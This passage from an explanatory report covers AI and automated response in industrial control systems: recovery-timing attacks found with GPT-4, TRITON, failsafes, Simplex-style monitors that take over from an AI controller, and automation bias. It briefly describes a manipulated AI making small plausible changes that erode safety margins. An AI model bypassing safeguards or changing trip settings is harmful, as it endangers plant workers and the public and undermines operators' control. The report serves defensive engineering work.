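where r is the rate of rise, τ is the time the valve takes to close, H is the tank's capacity and h is the level when recovery starts. Starting at 95 would have left just enough room. In the town's tank from earlier sections, where the water rises 10 millimetres a minute, a 3-second delay adds only half a millimetre. Slow processes are much more forgiving.

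The more troubling example is a simulated chemical plant. Its reactor produces gases that a scrubber neutralises before release, and the reactor and scrubber share cooling and neutralising resources. The attacker gradually pushes the reactor towards higher temperature and pressure while staying within its permitted limits. The plant then detects the attack and cuts off the attacker's access. An operator follows the correct procedure by reducing the feed, increasing cooling and sending excess gas to the scrubber.

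The reactor starts to stabilise, but the scrubber now has more gas to treat while the plant is already under strain. Continuing the recovery raises the risk of releasing untreated toxic gas. In a related scenario, the reactor needed about 150 seconds to recover, but the equipment treating its waste reached its limit after 105 seconds.

An emergency stop isn't always safe. In a miniature factory, two robots were about to collide and could not slow down in time, but stopping one abruptly could make it drop the part it was carrying.

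### How the RISK study worked

The tool first extracts rules from a plant's PLC programs, alarm settings and recovery procedures. It then uses records of normal operation to estimate how quickly the plant approaches each limit and how quickly recovery brings it back. A language model, GPT-4, proposes manipulations that might leave too little room for recovery. The tool rejects any that break the plant's limits and runs the rest on a virtual PLC. It uses fixed rules, not GPT-4, to determine whether the recovery succeeded.

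Abbas and colleagues used three testbeds: the miniature factory, the chemical plant and a water treatment plant. The last two combined real PLCs with simulated processes. The researchers screened scenarios on virtual PLCs, confirmed the failures on real PLCs, and then repeated the scenarios with stronger defences.

| Testbed | Scenarios | Too late to recover | Too late with stronger defences |
|---|---|---|---|
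| Miniature factory | 188 | 137 (73%) | 38 (20%) |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 (77%) | 39 (23%) |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 (78%) | 34 (22%) |
| All | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) |

Recovery was infeasible in 222 of the 392 failures and unsafe in the other 170. The tool was searching for attacks that would defeat recovery and had the plant's own documents, so the 76% does not estimate how often real attacks would do so. Two existing attack generators that do not consider recovery produced such failures only 7% and 8% of the time. An ordinary attacker may therefore rarely cause one, but a well-informed attacker who wants to probably could.

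Better detectors prevented fewer failures than the stronger defences did. One research detector raised the alarm early enough to prevent 28% of the 392 failures, and another prevented 20%. The stronger defences, which combined earlier alarms, limits on how quickly equipment can change, and more gradual recovery steps, prevented 72%. Abbas and colleagues chose these measures from standard safety engineering without tailoring them to the attacks, which makes the result more convincing. However, they tested the measures only as a package, so the study does not show how much each one helped.

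In the experiments, a program carried out the recovery by following fixed rules, so the findings apply directly to automated response, though not to an AI system that chooses its own actions. A skilled operator might improvise a better recovery, but the median time left at detection was only 5 seconds in the factory, 7 at the water plant and 18 at the chemical plant.

The testbeds had no separate safety instrumented system. In a real plant, such a system might act before a tank overflows or gas escapes, so the study is better evidence that correct responses can fail than that they would cause a disaster.

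### Provoking a response

Where separate protection does exist, an attacker may want to trigger it. Abbas and colleagues also examined the steam boiler of a commercial fertiliser plant, using its control program, its procedures and 12 days of operating records. They worked offline with a simulator and sent no commands to the plant.

In one scenario, an attacker lowers the boiler's water level while keeping every setting within its limits. The plant detects the attack, removes the attacker's access and begins the correct recovery, yet the level keeps falling until the boiler shuts down. The shutdown prevents further danger, but the attacker has still stopped production. Plant engineers confirmed that the problem was relevant, and the plant then revised its guidance to include earlier intervention and checks that valves respond.

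Attackers have triggered protective actions outside simulators too. The false radio-stop signals in Poland in 2023 halted trains by activating a mechanism meant to prevent collisions. In 2017 the attackers behind TRITON, covered in the next section, set off shutdowns at a petrochemical plant, apparently by accident.

An automated responder gives an attacker more actions to trigger, often with less access than carrying them out directly would require. An intruder who can't reach a PLC may still be able to send traffic that looks like an attack on it. If the responder blocks whichever computer seems to be the source, the intruder can try to make the traffic appear to come from the operator's own workstation.

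Suppose the waterworks disconnects its water tower for an hour after each serious alarm. An intruder who can cause one alarm an hour can keep the tower disconnected indefinitely. In the previous section's example, isolating a segment cost 10 units and a successful attack cost 1,000. At 24 isolations a day, the defence costs 240 units a day, so in just over four days it costs more than a successful attack.

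The expected-cost rule alone does not catch this, because it is applied to one alarm at a time. These alarms really do come from an intruder, so applying the rule leads to isolation every time. A limit of two isolations a day without a person's approval would cap the cost at 20 units. But an intruder could use up the limit and then begin the real attack, so when the system reaches its limit, it should call someone urgently and keep milder responses available, such as blocking a single connection.

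All three attackers in the KTH experiment were trying to corrupt a water tank, so the results do not show how the defender would cope with an attacker trying to make it reset the PLCs. Researchers need to test learned responders against this tactic.

### The cost of doing nothing

Harm would still occur without automated responses. At Hatch, the water level was falling because the reactor had lost its feedwater, and staying at full power would have boiled away more water. In British air traffic control, letting a wrong route through could have endangered aircraft.

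In the Iberian blackout, automatic disconnections drove the cascade, but slow manual action also contributed. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. Operators had switched some off when the voltage was low, and a few minutes later, at 12:32, only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time, so ENTSO-E's panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

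This is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for AI. A shunt reactor serves one purpose, staff can measure its effect, and a fairly simple rule can determine when to connect it. AI may be useful when the right action depends on many uncertain signs, but those cases are also harder to test. A fixed rule is normally the better first choice wherever it is fast and good enough.

Slow processes allow a middle course. If a tank will not overflow for 100 minutes, the system can cut the vendor's link immediately, call a technician and leave the pumps running. The RISK results suggest calculating how long recovery takes and working backwards to the latest safe moment to begin. If the technician needs 40 minutes to arrive and 10 to close the valve, the system has to call within 50 minutes, so it cannot wait an hour for better evidence.

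### When a wrong response is cheap

A mistaken response does little harm if staff can undo it, its effects stay local, it ends quickly and the system cannot repeat it too often.

Undoing a response can be harder than it looks. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency lost much of the use of its classified internal network for three days. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patches to the programming language PHP, which caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who linked the outage to fixing flaws in PHP. Toropin and Tucker (2026) report in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that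 the agency itself called the work "scheduled routine maintenance".

This was an office network, and none of these reports describes the patching as automatic, so the outage is weak evidence about automated response in OT. It does show that a restart, which the KTH experiment treated as instant and always successful, can go badly wrong. Before software gets permission to restart a PLC, staff should practise restoring that PLC model from a backup, including after a failed restart. They should also check whether the same bad input would still be present after a restart, because the restart would then be useless, as the British flight system showed.

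An action taken locally should also have only local effects. Disconnecting one Spanish solar farm was a small change to a large grid, but it changed the voltage for its neighbours. At the waterworks, a pumping station may affect only its own tank, or it may feed two others further along the pipe. Engineers have to trace these connections before deciding that an action is safe to automate.

How long an interruption a plant can tolerate depends on what it has in reserve. With 3 metres of water in the town's tank, stopping the pumps for ten minutes hardly matters, but a three-hour stop would empty it. The usable reserve may also be smaller than it seems. Britain's air traffic system stored four hours of flight data, but NATS said it would need to restrict flights after about two hours because staff could not keep up with changes by hand. An automated response that expires on its own can limit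 how long a mistake lasts, provided that reconnecting or restarting is safe.

Rate limits need to cover the whole group of machines as well as each machine. If ten water towers are each limited to one automatic restart a day, a bad software update could still restart all ten in the same minute. A shared limit could allow one restart at a time and require normal readings from the restarted tower before the next restart begins. This would slow the defence against an attack on all ten, so the waterworks also needs someone who can lift the limit.

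A limit inside one utility doesn't address mistakes that many utilities make at once. If a vendor supplies the same AI responder to a hundred waterworks, one faulty update could cause the same wrong action at all of them, just as shared software caused the same wrong action in Britain's primary and backup flight systems. Vendors can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a few sites first and observing it there, including through a period of heavy demand, before releasing it to the rest.

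## What failsafes protect the physical process when the AI is wrong?

Rate limits and staged updates stop a mistaken command from spreading, but the first such command can still reach a valve, so failsafes have to limit the harm it does. A failsafe moves a system to a safe state, or to a simpler way of running, when something fails. Nearly all the designs in use predate AI, so most of the evidence about them comes from conventional automation.

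### Stopping, switching to a backup or doing less

A fail-safe design stops when something breaks. A fail-operational design carries on at full service using a backup. Under graceful degradation, the system keeps running but does less, or does it less well.

| System | Best general approach | What happens if its AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Fail-safe | The brakes clamp on and the train waits |
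| Water plant | Graceful degradation | The PLC fills the tank between two fixed levels, and the electricity bill rises |
| Power grid | Fail-operational | A second controller takes over at once, because generation has to match demand at every moment |

Part of a system can need a different failsafe from the whole. A grid has to keep running, but a faulty line on it should disconnect. If the main relay fails to open the line's breaker, a backup relay opens another one after a few tenths of a second. At a waterworks, a chlorine pump that runs too fast should stop, but the water flow must then stop too, or the town receives untreated water.

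Fail-operational designs are expensive because the backup must always be ready and must not fail for the same reasons as the original. A second copy of the same AI model is therefore a poor backup, as the British flight-planning failure showed.

### Safety instrumented systems

Many refineries and chemical plants have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which acts only when the process becomes dangerous. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists the usual parts of an SIS as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements. The logic solver is the computer that determines whether to act, and the final control element is usually a valve or a breaker.

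A simple SIS for a water tank might consist of a float switch near the top, a small logic unit and a second inlet valve with a spring. An electric current holds the valve open. If the float rises, a wire breaks or the power fails, the current stops and the spring shuts the valve. Many faults in the SIS itself therefore leave the valve shut, which is the safe state.

Some faults in a failsafe stay hidden until the plant needs it. A tank's float may stick, and nobody would know until the tank overflowed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how likely it is to fail when needed.

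| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

These figures apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

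The probability of failure on demand depends heavily on how often staff test the equipment. Suppose hidden faults disable the float switch at a rate λ of 0.01 a year, and staff test it every T years. A fault lasts on average for half the time between tests, so the probability is about λT/2. With yearly tests this is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range, but with a test every four years it is 0.02, which only reaches SIL 1.

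If the ordinary controls would overfill the tank once every two years, a float switch that fails 1 time in 200 reduces this to one overflow in 400 years. An AI controller can make overflows more frequent without changing the safety system. Suppose it runs the tank fuller to save electricity, and the switch has to act six times a year. The tank would then overflow about once in 33 years, and the switch would no longer count as a low-demand safety function. Before installing the AI, engineers need to estimate how often the safety system will have to act.

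### Independence from the AI

The 400-year figure also holds only if the controls and the safety system fail for separate reasons. Suppose both use the same level sensor, and a stuck sensor causes one in ten of the overfilling events. In those events the safety system gets a normal reading and does nothing. The tank would overflow about once in 19 years, however good the rest of the safety system is.

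The protection should have its own sensor, logic and valve, and the AI should have no way to change its settings. Koelemij (2026), drawing on more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that AI may advise, coordinate and optimise, but should never modify shutdown logic, change trip settings or bypass a safeguard. His reason is that process safety is based on the assumption that any operator, controller or sensor will eventually be wrong, so the plant has to stay safe when that happens. Making the AI more trustworthy helps but does not replace this protection.

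Koelemij is especially concerned about a manipulated AI that makes a series of small, plausible changes that together use up the plant's safety margin. A float switch handles this well because it responds to the water level, regardless of which decisions raised it. But it only protects against overflow. If nobody foresaw that the AI could also wear out the pumps or let water go stale in the pipes, there may be no safeguard against either.

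Keeping AI out of the protection layer has a drawback, since a learned model might detect some dangers before any fixed limit is reached. One compromise is to let the model request a shutdown but never block or delay one. Its failures would then cause extra shutdowns without removing any protection. This suits a process that can stop with little disruption, such as one pump among several, much better than a power station.

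### Why learned models are hard to certify

Engineers can list the ways a float switch fails and test each one. The main international document on doing the same for AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes several obstacles. India adopted this technical report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

Designers of a learned model choose training data instead of writing a specification, so they have no list of required behaviours to check the model against. In ordinary software, an engineer can add a rule for one hazard and test it alone, but adding training examples for one hazard may change how a learned model handles another. Tests also cover a learned model less completely than ordinary code, because the program's structure no longer matches that of the problem. If the plant changes, earlier test results may not apply.

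Showing that a model is safe enough by testing alone would take a very large number of trials. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Meeting the minimum for SIL 2 would therefore take about 300 tests without a failure, and SIL 3 would take about 3,000. A tank that nearly overflows once every two years would take 600 years to produce 300 tests, so nearly all of them have to run in simulation. TR 5469 notes that these statistics are valid only if the test data resemble what the system meets in service. Retraining produces a new model, which has to be tested from the start.

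TR 5469 sorts AI into classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, while Class II needs extra methods as well. According to the report, Class III had no known adequate methods at the time of publication, and deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

What the AI is allowed to affect matters as much as its class. The strictest usage levels cover AI that makes decisions inside a safety function. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs that function. At Level D, separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function, and existing standards are enough for every class, including Class III. The read-only model behind a data diode would probably qualify for Level D, provided its advice could not lead staff to weaken the protection. This is a strong practical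 argument for separation, because it avoids an unsolved certification problem.

### The new standards

IEC members finished voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 Part 1 on 13 November 2026. The new edition will replace the 2010 one and clarify how the standard applies to AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The draft scope of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, covers Class I software. It covers Class II software only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it provides only that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

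TS 22440 is still in preparation. Its first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used to design or check safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new IEC 61508 may therefore come out before the document it relies on for most machine learning.

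Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. He added that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used AI, if it would have prevented an accident. That day seems far off for a water tank, because a float switch already does the job. It may come sooner for tasks such as spotting a person on a railway line, where no simple sensor works as well.

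### Runtime assurance

A plant can use an AI controller that nobody can certify if a simpler controller is ready to take over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to upgrade control software safely. An advanced controller, which nobody has to trust, normally runs the process. A simple controller, which engineers have tested thoroughly, can keep the process safe but runs it less efficiently. A monitor watches the process and switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state that controller can't recover from.

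The monitor's timing is the difficult part. One example is a tall, narrow tank at a treatment works that overflows at 10 metres. An AI controls the inlet valve to save electricity, and the simple controller is the PLC's old program, which closes the valve when the tank is full. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 2 centimetres a second. Sensing the level takes 2 seconds, closing the valve takes 30 seconds, and the sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres.

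A monitor that waited for a reading of 9.9 metres would be much too late. In the worst case the water keeps rising at full speed for 32 seconds after it reaches the switching level, which adds 64 centimetres. The sensor error takes another 5. The monitor must therefore switch at

h = H − r·(t₁ + t₂) − e = 10 − 0.02 × (2 + 30) − 0.05 = 9.31 metres,

where H is the height of the tank, r is the fastest possible rise, t₁ and t₂ are the sensing and closing times, and e is the sensor error. If the sensor reads 9.31 when the true level is 9.36, the water stops exactly at the brim. A real design would add a further margin.

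This calculation is slightly pessimistic for valves that cut the flow well before they finish closing. But other valves stop most of the flow only at the end of their travel, so engineers should not rely on this extra margin without measuring it.

| Change to the tank | Latest switching level |
|---|---|
| None | 9.31 m |
| The valve closes in 10 seconds | 9.71 m |
| The monitor checks the level only every 10 seconds | 9.11 m |
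| The sensor may err by 20 cm | 9.16 m |
| A second pump raises the fastest rise to 3 cm a second | 8.99 m |
| The fastest rise is only 1 cm a minute | 9.94 m |

A faster valve lets the AI use 40 centimetres more of the tank, which may help more than any improvement to the model. A separate shutdown valve that closes in 10 seconds would also work if the main valve jammed.

The monitor has to use the fastest possible rate of rise, not the current one, because the AI's next command could be the worst possible. If the water were rising at only half a centimetre a second, a formula based on the current rate would allow the AI to continue up to 9.79 metres. The AI could then open the valve fully at 9.78 metres, and the simple controller would have no time to recover. The monitor can use a lower rate only if something outside the AI physically limits the flow.

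Returning control to the AI also needs a rule. If the AI regained control as soon as the level fell below 9.31 metres, it might refill the tank at once, and the two controllers would keep swapping and wear out the valve. The PLC could keep control until the level falls to 8.5 metres, and require an operator's approval after a second switch in one day.

### Safety filters and output limits

A safety filter corrects the AI's commands without taking over completely. For the tank, it could let the water rise no faster than 0.01 × (9.31 − h) metres a second, where h is the level in metres. The AI could then fill at 1 centimetre a second when the level is 8.31 metres, but at only 1 millimetre a second when it is 9.21 metres. The level would approach 9.31 metres more and more slowly, and the monitor would seldom have to act. Mathematicians call this a barrier function. TR 5469 notes that such methods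 tend to be conservative and do not actively steer a system back towards safer conditions, so it suggests using them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

A plain limit on the AI's output is simpler still. The PLC might accept only target levels between 2.6 and 3.4 metres, as in the waterworks example earlier. This works for a target level, but a limit on the valve position would give less protection, because a half-open valve is safe when the tank is half empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. TR 5469 makes the same objection to fixed output limits for any process that responds slowly to commands. It also warns that a very tight limit leaves the AI nothing useful to do, because the AI ends up imitating the limiter.

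### Evidence from vehicles and test plants

The best field evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. US F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It repeatedly predicts whether a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up hard, would still clear the ground. If the pilot has almost run out of time to recover, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system is conventional automation, and its recovery manoeuvre is unusually reliable because the safe direction is nearly always up. A chemical plant may have no equivalent manoeuvre, and some recovery actions cause a new hazard.

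The RISK experiments give some support for acting early in industrial processes, since the stronger defences prevented most of the recovery failures. Those defences did not include a Simplex controller, so the result provides little evidence about any particular monitor.

In cars, the difficulty is recognising that the AI has failed. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects when a car's AI is wrong but reports no error, and then triggers the safe state. It argues that engineers could certify the monitor, instead of the whole AI, under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The argument depends on the monitor catching nearly all dangerous failures. This is much harder to show for a car, whose camera may miss a pedestrian, than for a tank, where a single measurement shows the danger.

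### Heartbeat timers

An AI system can also stop working, which a heartbeat timer, or watchdog, detects. For example, the AI sends the PLC a message with a rising number every 10 seconds, and the PLC takes over after three missed messages.

In those 30 seconds the tall tank could gain 60 centimetres, so the timer cannot replace the level monitor. The timer is more useful when the AI stops with the valve closed, because the tank would then drain slowly without setting off the high-level alarm. Instead of continuing to wait for a command, the PLC resumes its own program within 30 seconds.

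A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. If one part of the software sends the heartbeat while another calculates the valve position, the heartbeat can continue after the calculation has frozen. The number sent in the heartbeat should therefore come from the same calculation as the command. Even then, the heartbeat will continue on schedule if the model produces wrong outputs with high confidence or an intruder controls it.

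### When to go back to non-AI automation

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They also want every process that uses AI to have a way back to traditional automation or manual operation, and they want safety and incident procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies give no numerical thresholds, which is reasonable because a safe threshold for a water tank might be useless on a grid. For the waterworks, a first set might look like this:

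| Warning sign | Illustrative threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing heartbeat | Three messages | The PLC takes over |
| Two level sensors disagree | More than 10 cm for one minute | The PLC takes over, using the safer reading |
| Poor demand forecasts | More than 20% wrong for two hours | The PLC takes over until an engineer has checked the model |
| Commands outside the permitted range | More than three in a day | The PLC takes over and alerts staff |

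When a tank's level sensors disagree, the safer reading is the higher one for preventing an overflow and the lower one for preventing an empty tank. If they disagree by a wide margin, someone has to check the tank in person.

These thresholds can be fairly sensitive because returning to the old program unnecessarily only uses some extra electricity. The model's own confidence is a poor trigger. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so the signs in the table come from outside the model wherever possible.

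The old automation also has to stay usable. If the AI has run the waterworks for five years, staff may have replaced a pump or connected a new housing estate without updating the PLC's fixed levels. Running on the old program for one day a month would reveal outdated levels while the AI is still available. On a grid, sites should stagger their return to the old automation by at least a few seconds, because a sudden change in output from many sites at once could cause trouble.

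### Shared causes and wrong assumptions

A second float switch helps less than it seems to, because some faults disable both switches. If each switch has a 0.005 probability of failure on demand and they fail independently, both will fail on about 1 demand in 30,000. If one fault in ten affects both, perhaps because they came from the same batch or because ice blocks them together, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,900, and nearly all of those failures come from the shared faults. According to the IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508-2 adds requirements on these common-cause failures.

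Two AI models trained on the same data have the same weakness. TR 5469 suggests diversity in training data, development teams, sensors and hardware, though it gives no figure for how much independence this provides. A float switch and a learned model are probably more diverse than any two learned models.

A failsafe can also work as designed but rely on an assumption that is no longer true. If the treatment works adds a second pump but leaves the switching level at 9.31 metres, the water could rise by 96 centimetres during the recovery and the tank would overflow, even though every component would pass its test. Changes to pumps, valves and pipes should therefore trigger a new calculation, even when the software has not changed.

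A failsafe may rest on a wrong assumption about which state is safe. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami cut power to the controls of Unit 1's emergency condenser, which could cool the reactor without pumps. The control logic treated the loss of power as a possible broken pipe and signalled the condenser's valves to close. This would have kept radioactive steam in if a pipe had broken, but none had, and the reactor lost the cooling it needed. The logic was fixed and dated from the 1960s, and an AI might have made a better or a worse choice. Designers of either kind of system have to ask what else could produce the signal that triggers the failsafe.

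### TRITON

Safety integrity levels (SILs) describe how equipment performs against accidental failures, so a SIL 3 rating does not mean that an attack will fail 999 times in 1,000. An attacker can look for a condition in which the equipment fails and create it deliberately. The IEC says that IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider deliberate attack in the hazard analysis but otherwise leaves security to other standards.

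In 2017 attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which did not use AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others installed malware known as TRITON on a Schneider Electric safety system. They say the malware was meant to stop the system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal. No court has tested the allegations.

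Fortune (2022) reports that the plant worked with sulphur, which can explode if staff do not regulate it properly. To cause an explosion, an attacker would have needed to disable the safety system and also push the process into a dangerous state. The safety system is designed to prevent harm when the process becomes dangerous, so an attacker had reason to disable it first.

According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, an attacker gained remote access to an engineering workstation that could program the safety controllers. These controllers run the same program on several processors and compare the copies. When the attacker tried to reprogram them, the copies failed the comparison, so some controllers entered a failed safe state and shut the process down. The Washington Times (2017) reported that investigators at the security firm Mandiant had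 "moderate confidence" that the shutdown was accidental and that the attacker was working towards physical damage.

The failsafe therefore worked, but partly by luck. The Justice Department says a fault caused by the malware led to the shutdowns, and more careful attackers might have avoided that fault. The plant would then have kept running without working protection, while the operators' screens showed that it was in place. A yearly test might have found the problem, but the malware could also have been written to pass the test.

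The plant also missed a warning. Attackers used TRITON in June and again in August 2017, according to an FBI notice on IC3's website, and the indictment describes two emergency shutdowns. Nothing staff did after the first attack kept the intruders out. Operators should treat an unexplained shutdown as a possible attack until they find its cause, even though most will be ordinary faults. Even without an explosion, the attack closed the refinery for several days, according to a copy of a US government advisory on the security site Vulners.

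TRITON targeted one controller model running particular software versions, so the same code would not work at most plants. Schneider Electric has issued a patch, according to CISA's *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector*. But attackers can repeat the approach. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in 2018 the same group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

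An AI controller would make this kind of attack easier if it shared a network with the safety system. An intruder who took over both could disable the protection and then have the AI push the process into a dangerous state, using commands that look like its normal work. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and restricting which programs can run on the workstations that reach them. It also recommends controllers with a physical key switch that prevents reprogramming, and an alarm that sounds whenever a controller is in program mode. Neither an intruder nor an AI can turn the key over a network, but staff have to turn it back after maintenance. The controllers in the 2017 attack had such a switch, and staff had left it in the program position.

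## Can people take over and keep the service running?

Most failsafes depend on people at some point, as the key switch in the TRITON attack did. Someone has to turn a key, approve a restart or run the plant after the automatic system stops working, and all of these tasks take time and practice.

### Approval, veto and later review

Operators can have people oversee automated actions in three ways. Under approval, the software proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. Under a veto, the software acts unless a person stops it. Under later review, the software acts at once and a person then examines the record. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

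To intervene, a person has to notice an event, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The table compares illustrative times for these steps in three events. The first is a short circuit on a power line. In the second, the water in the treatment works' tall tank is at 4 metres when a controller wrongly holds the inlet valve open. The water rises 2 centimetres a second, so the tank overflows after five minutes. In the third, the inlet valve of the town's tank closes at night, and a technician has to drive there before the tank runs dry.

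| Step | Short circuit | Tall tank filling | Town tank draining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.2 seconds at best | 30 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Understand | Seconds or longer | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Decide | Seconds or longer | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Act | Seconds or longer | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Total needed | Many seconds | 4 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Time available | About 0.05 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

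People can only review the response to a short circuit afterwards, so engineers have to choose the relay's settings in advance. Approval would work for the tall tank with a minute to spare, but a two-minute phone call would take longer than that. All three arrangements could work for the town's tank, as long as the first alarm reaches someone who is awake.

A veto is useful only if the operator has time to understand the event before it expires. If the software gives the operator 30 seconds to stop it from closing the tall tank's valve, the operator will still be working out what happened when the time runs out. This hardly matters for the valve, because staff can reopen it, but it matters a great deal when the software is about to restart a PLC that may not start up again.

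Approval and veto differ most when no operator responds. If a tank is about to overflow, software that needs approval leaves the valve open and the tank overflows, while software that acts unless vetoed closes the valve. A utility should therefore prefer a veto when doing nothing is more dangerous than a wrong action, and approval when the reverse is true. Later review suits low-risk, reversible actions such as cutting a vendor's link, but the software can repeat a mistake until the next review.

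The times in the table also apply only to one event at a time. If a faulty update disturbs ten tanks at once and the operator needs four minutes for each, no one looks at the tenth for 36 minutes.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Even with enough time, people may check a machine's output poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output instead of checking other evidence. This bias leads them to miss problems the machine did not flag and to follow its wrong recommendations.

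In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

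If plant operators responded as these students did, requiring their approval would stop only about a third of an AI's wrong actions. But the students had little at stake, and their aid was conventional automation rather than AI.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, reports an experiment closer to control-room work, in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants checked too little of the evidence behind its diagnoses, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not everything. A waterworks could copy this training cheaply by including a few wrong recommendations in its exercises and telling staff afterwards.

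Automated systems also become harder to supervise as they become more dependable. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993), 24 people watched an automatic monitor while doing two other tasks. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

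A related problem is loss of awareness, where a person who no longer controls a process loses track of its condition. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were greatest when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. An AI that recommends or carries out a response makes such choices, unlike an anomaly detector, which only analyses information.

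Professional operators may do better. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the pattern seen in the laboratory, as suggested by the title of their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. These operators train constantly and work in teams with rich displays. A part-time technician at a small waterworks has none of these advantages, so the laboratory results may be a better guide to how that technician would perform.

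Much of the clearest recent evidence on AI advice comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI critically. Control-room operators can often check a gauge, which these doctors could not do, but they usually have less time.

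### Alarm overload

People also miss errors when too many alarms sound at once. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The alarms came from conventional equipment, and they obscured the few readings that would have explained the problem.

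Industry guidelines define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and recommend a long-run average of no more than about one every ten minutes. An AI that sends its own alerts adds to this load unless it replaces or groups existing ones. If an operator must approve every action the AI proposes, each proposal is another alert. If each takes four minutes to consider, one operator can handle at most 15 an hour while doing nothing else.

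False alarms cause harm more slowly, because people learn from them not to respond. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995) that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. Only 1.5% of the alarm minutes from the waterworks detector described earlier are real, so an operator who did the same would ignore nearly all of its warnings, including most of the true ones.

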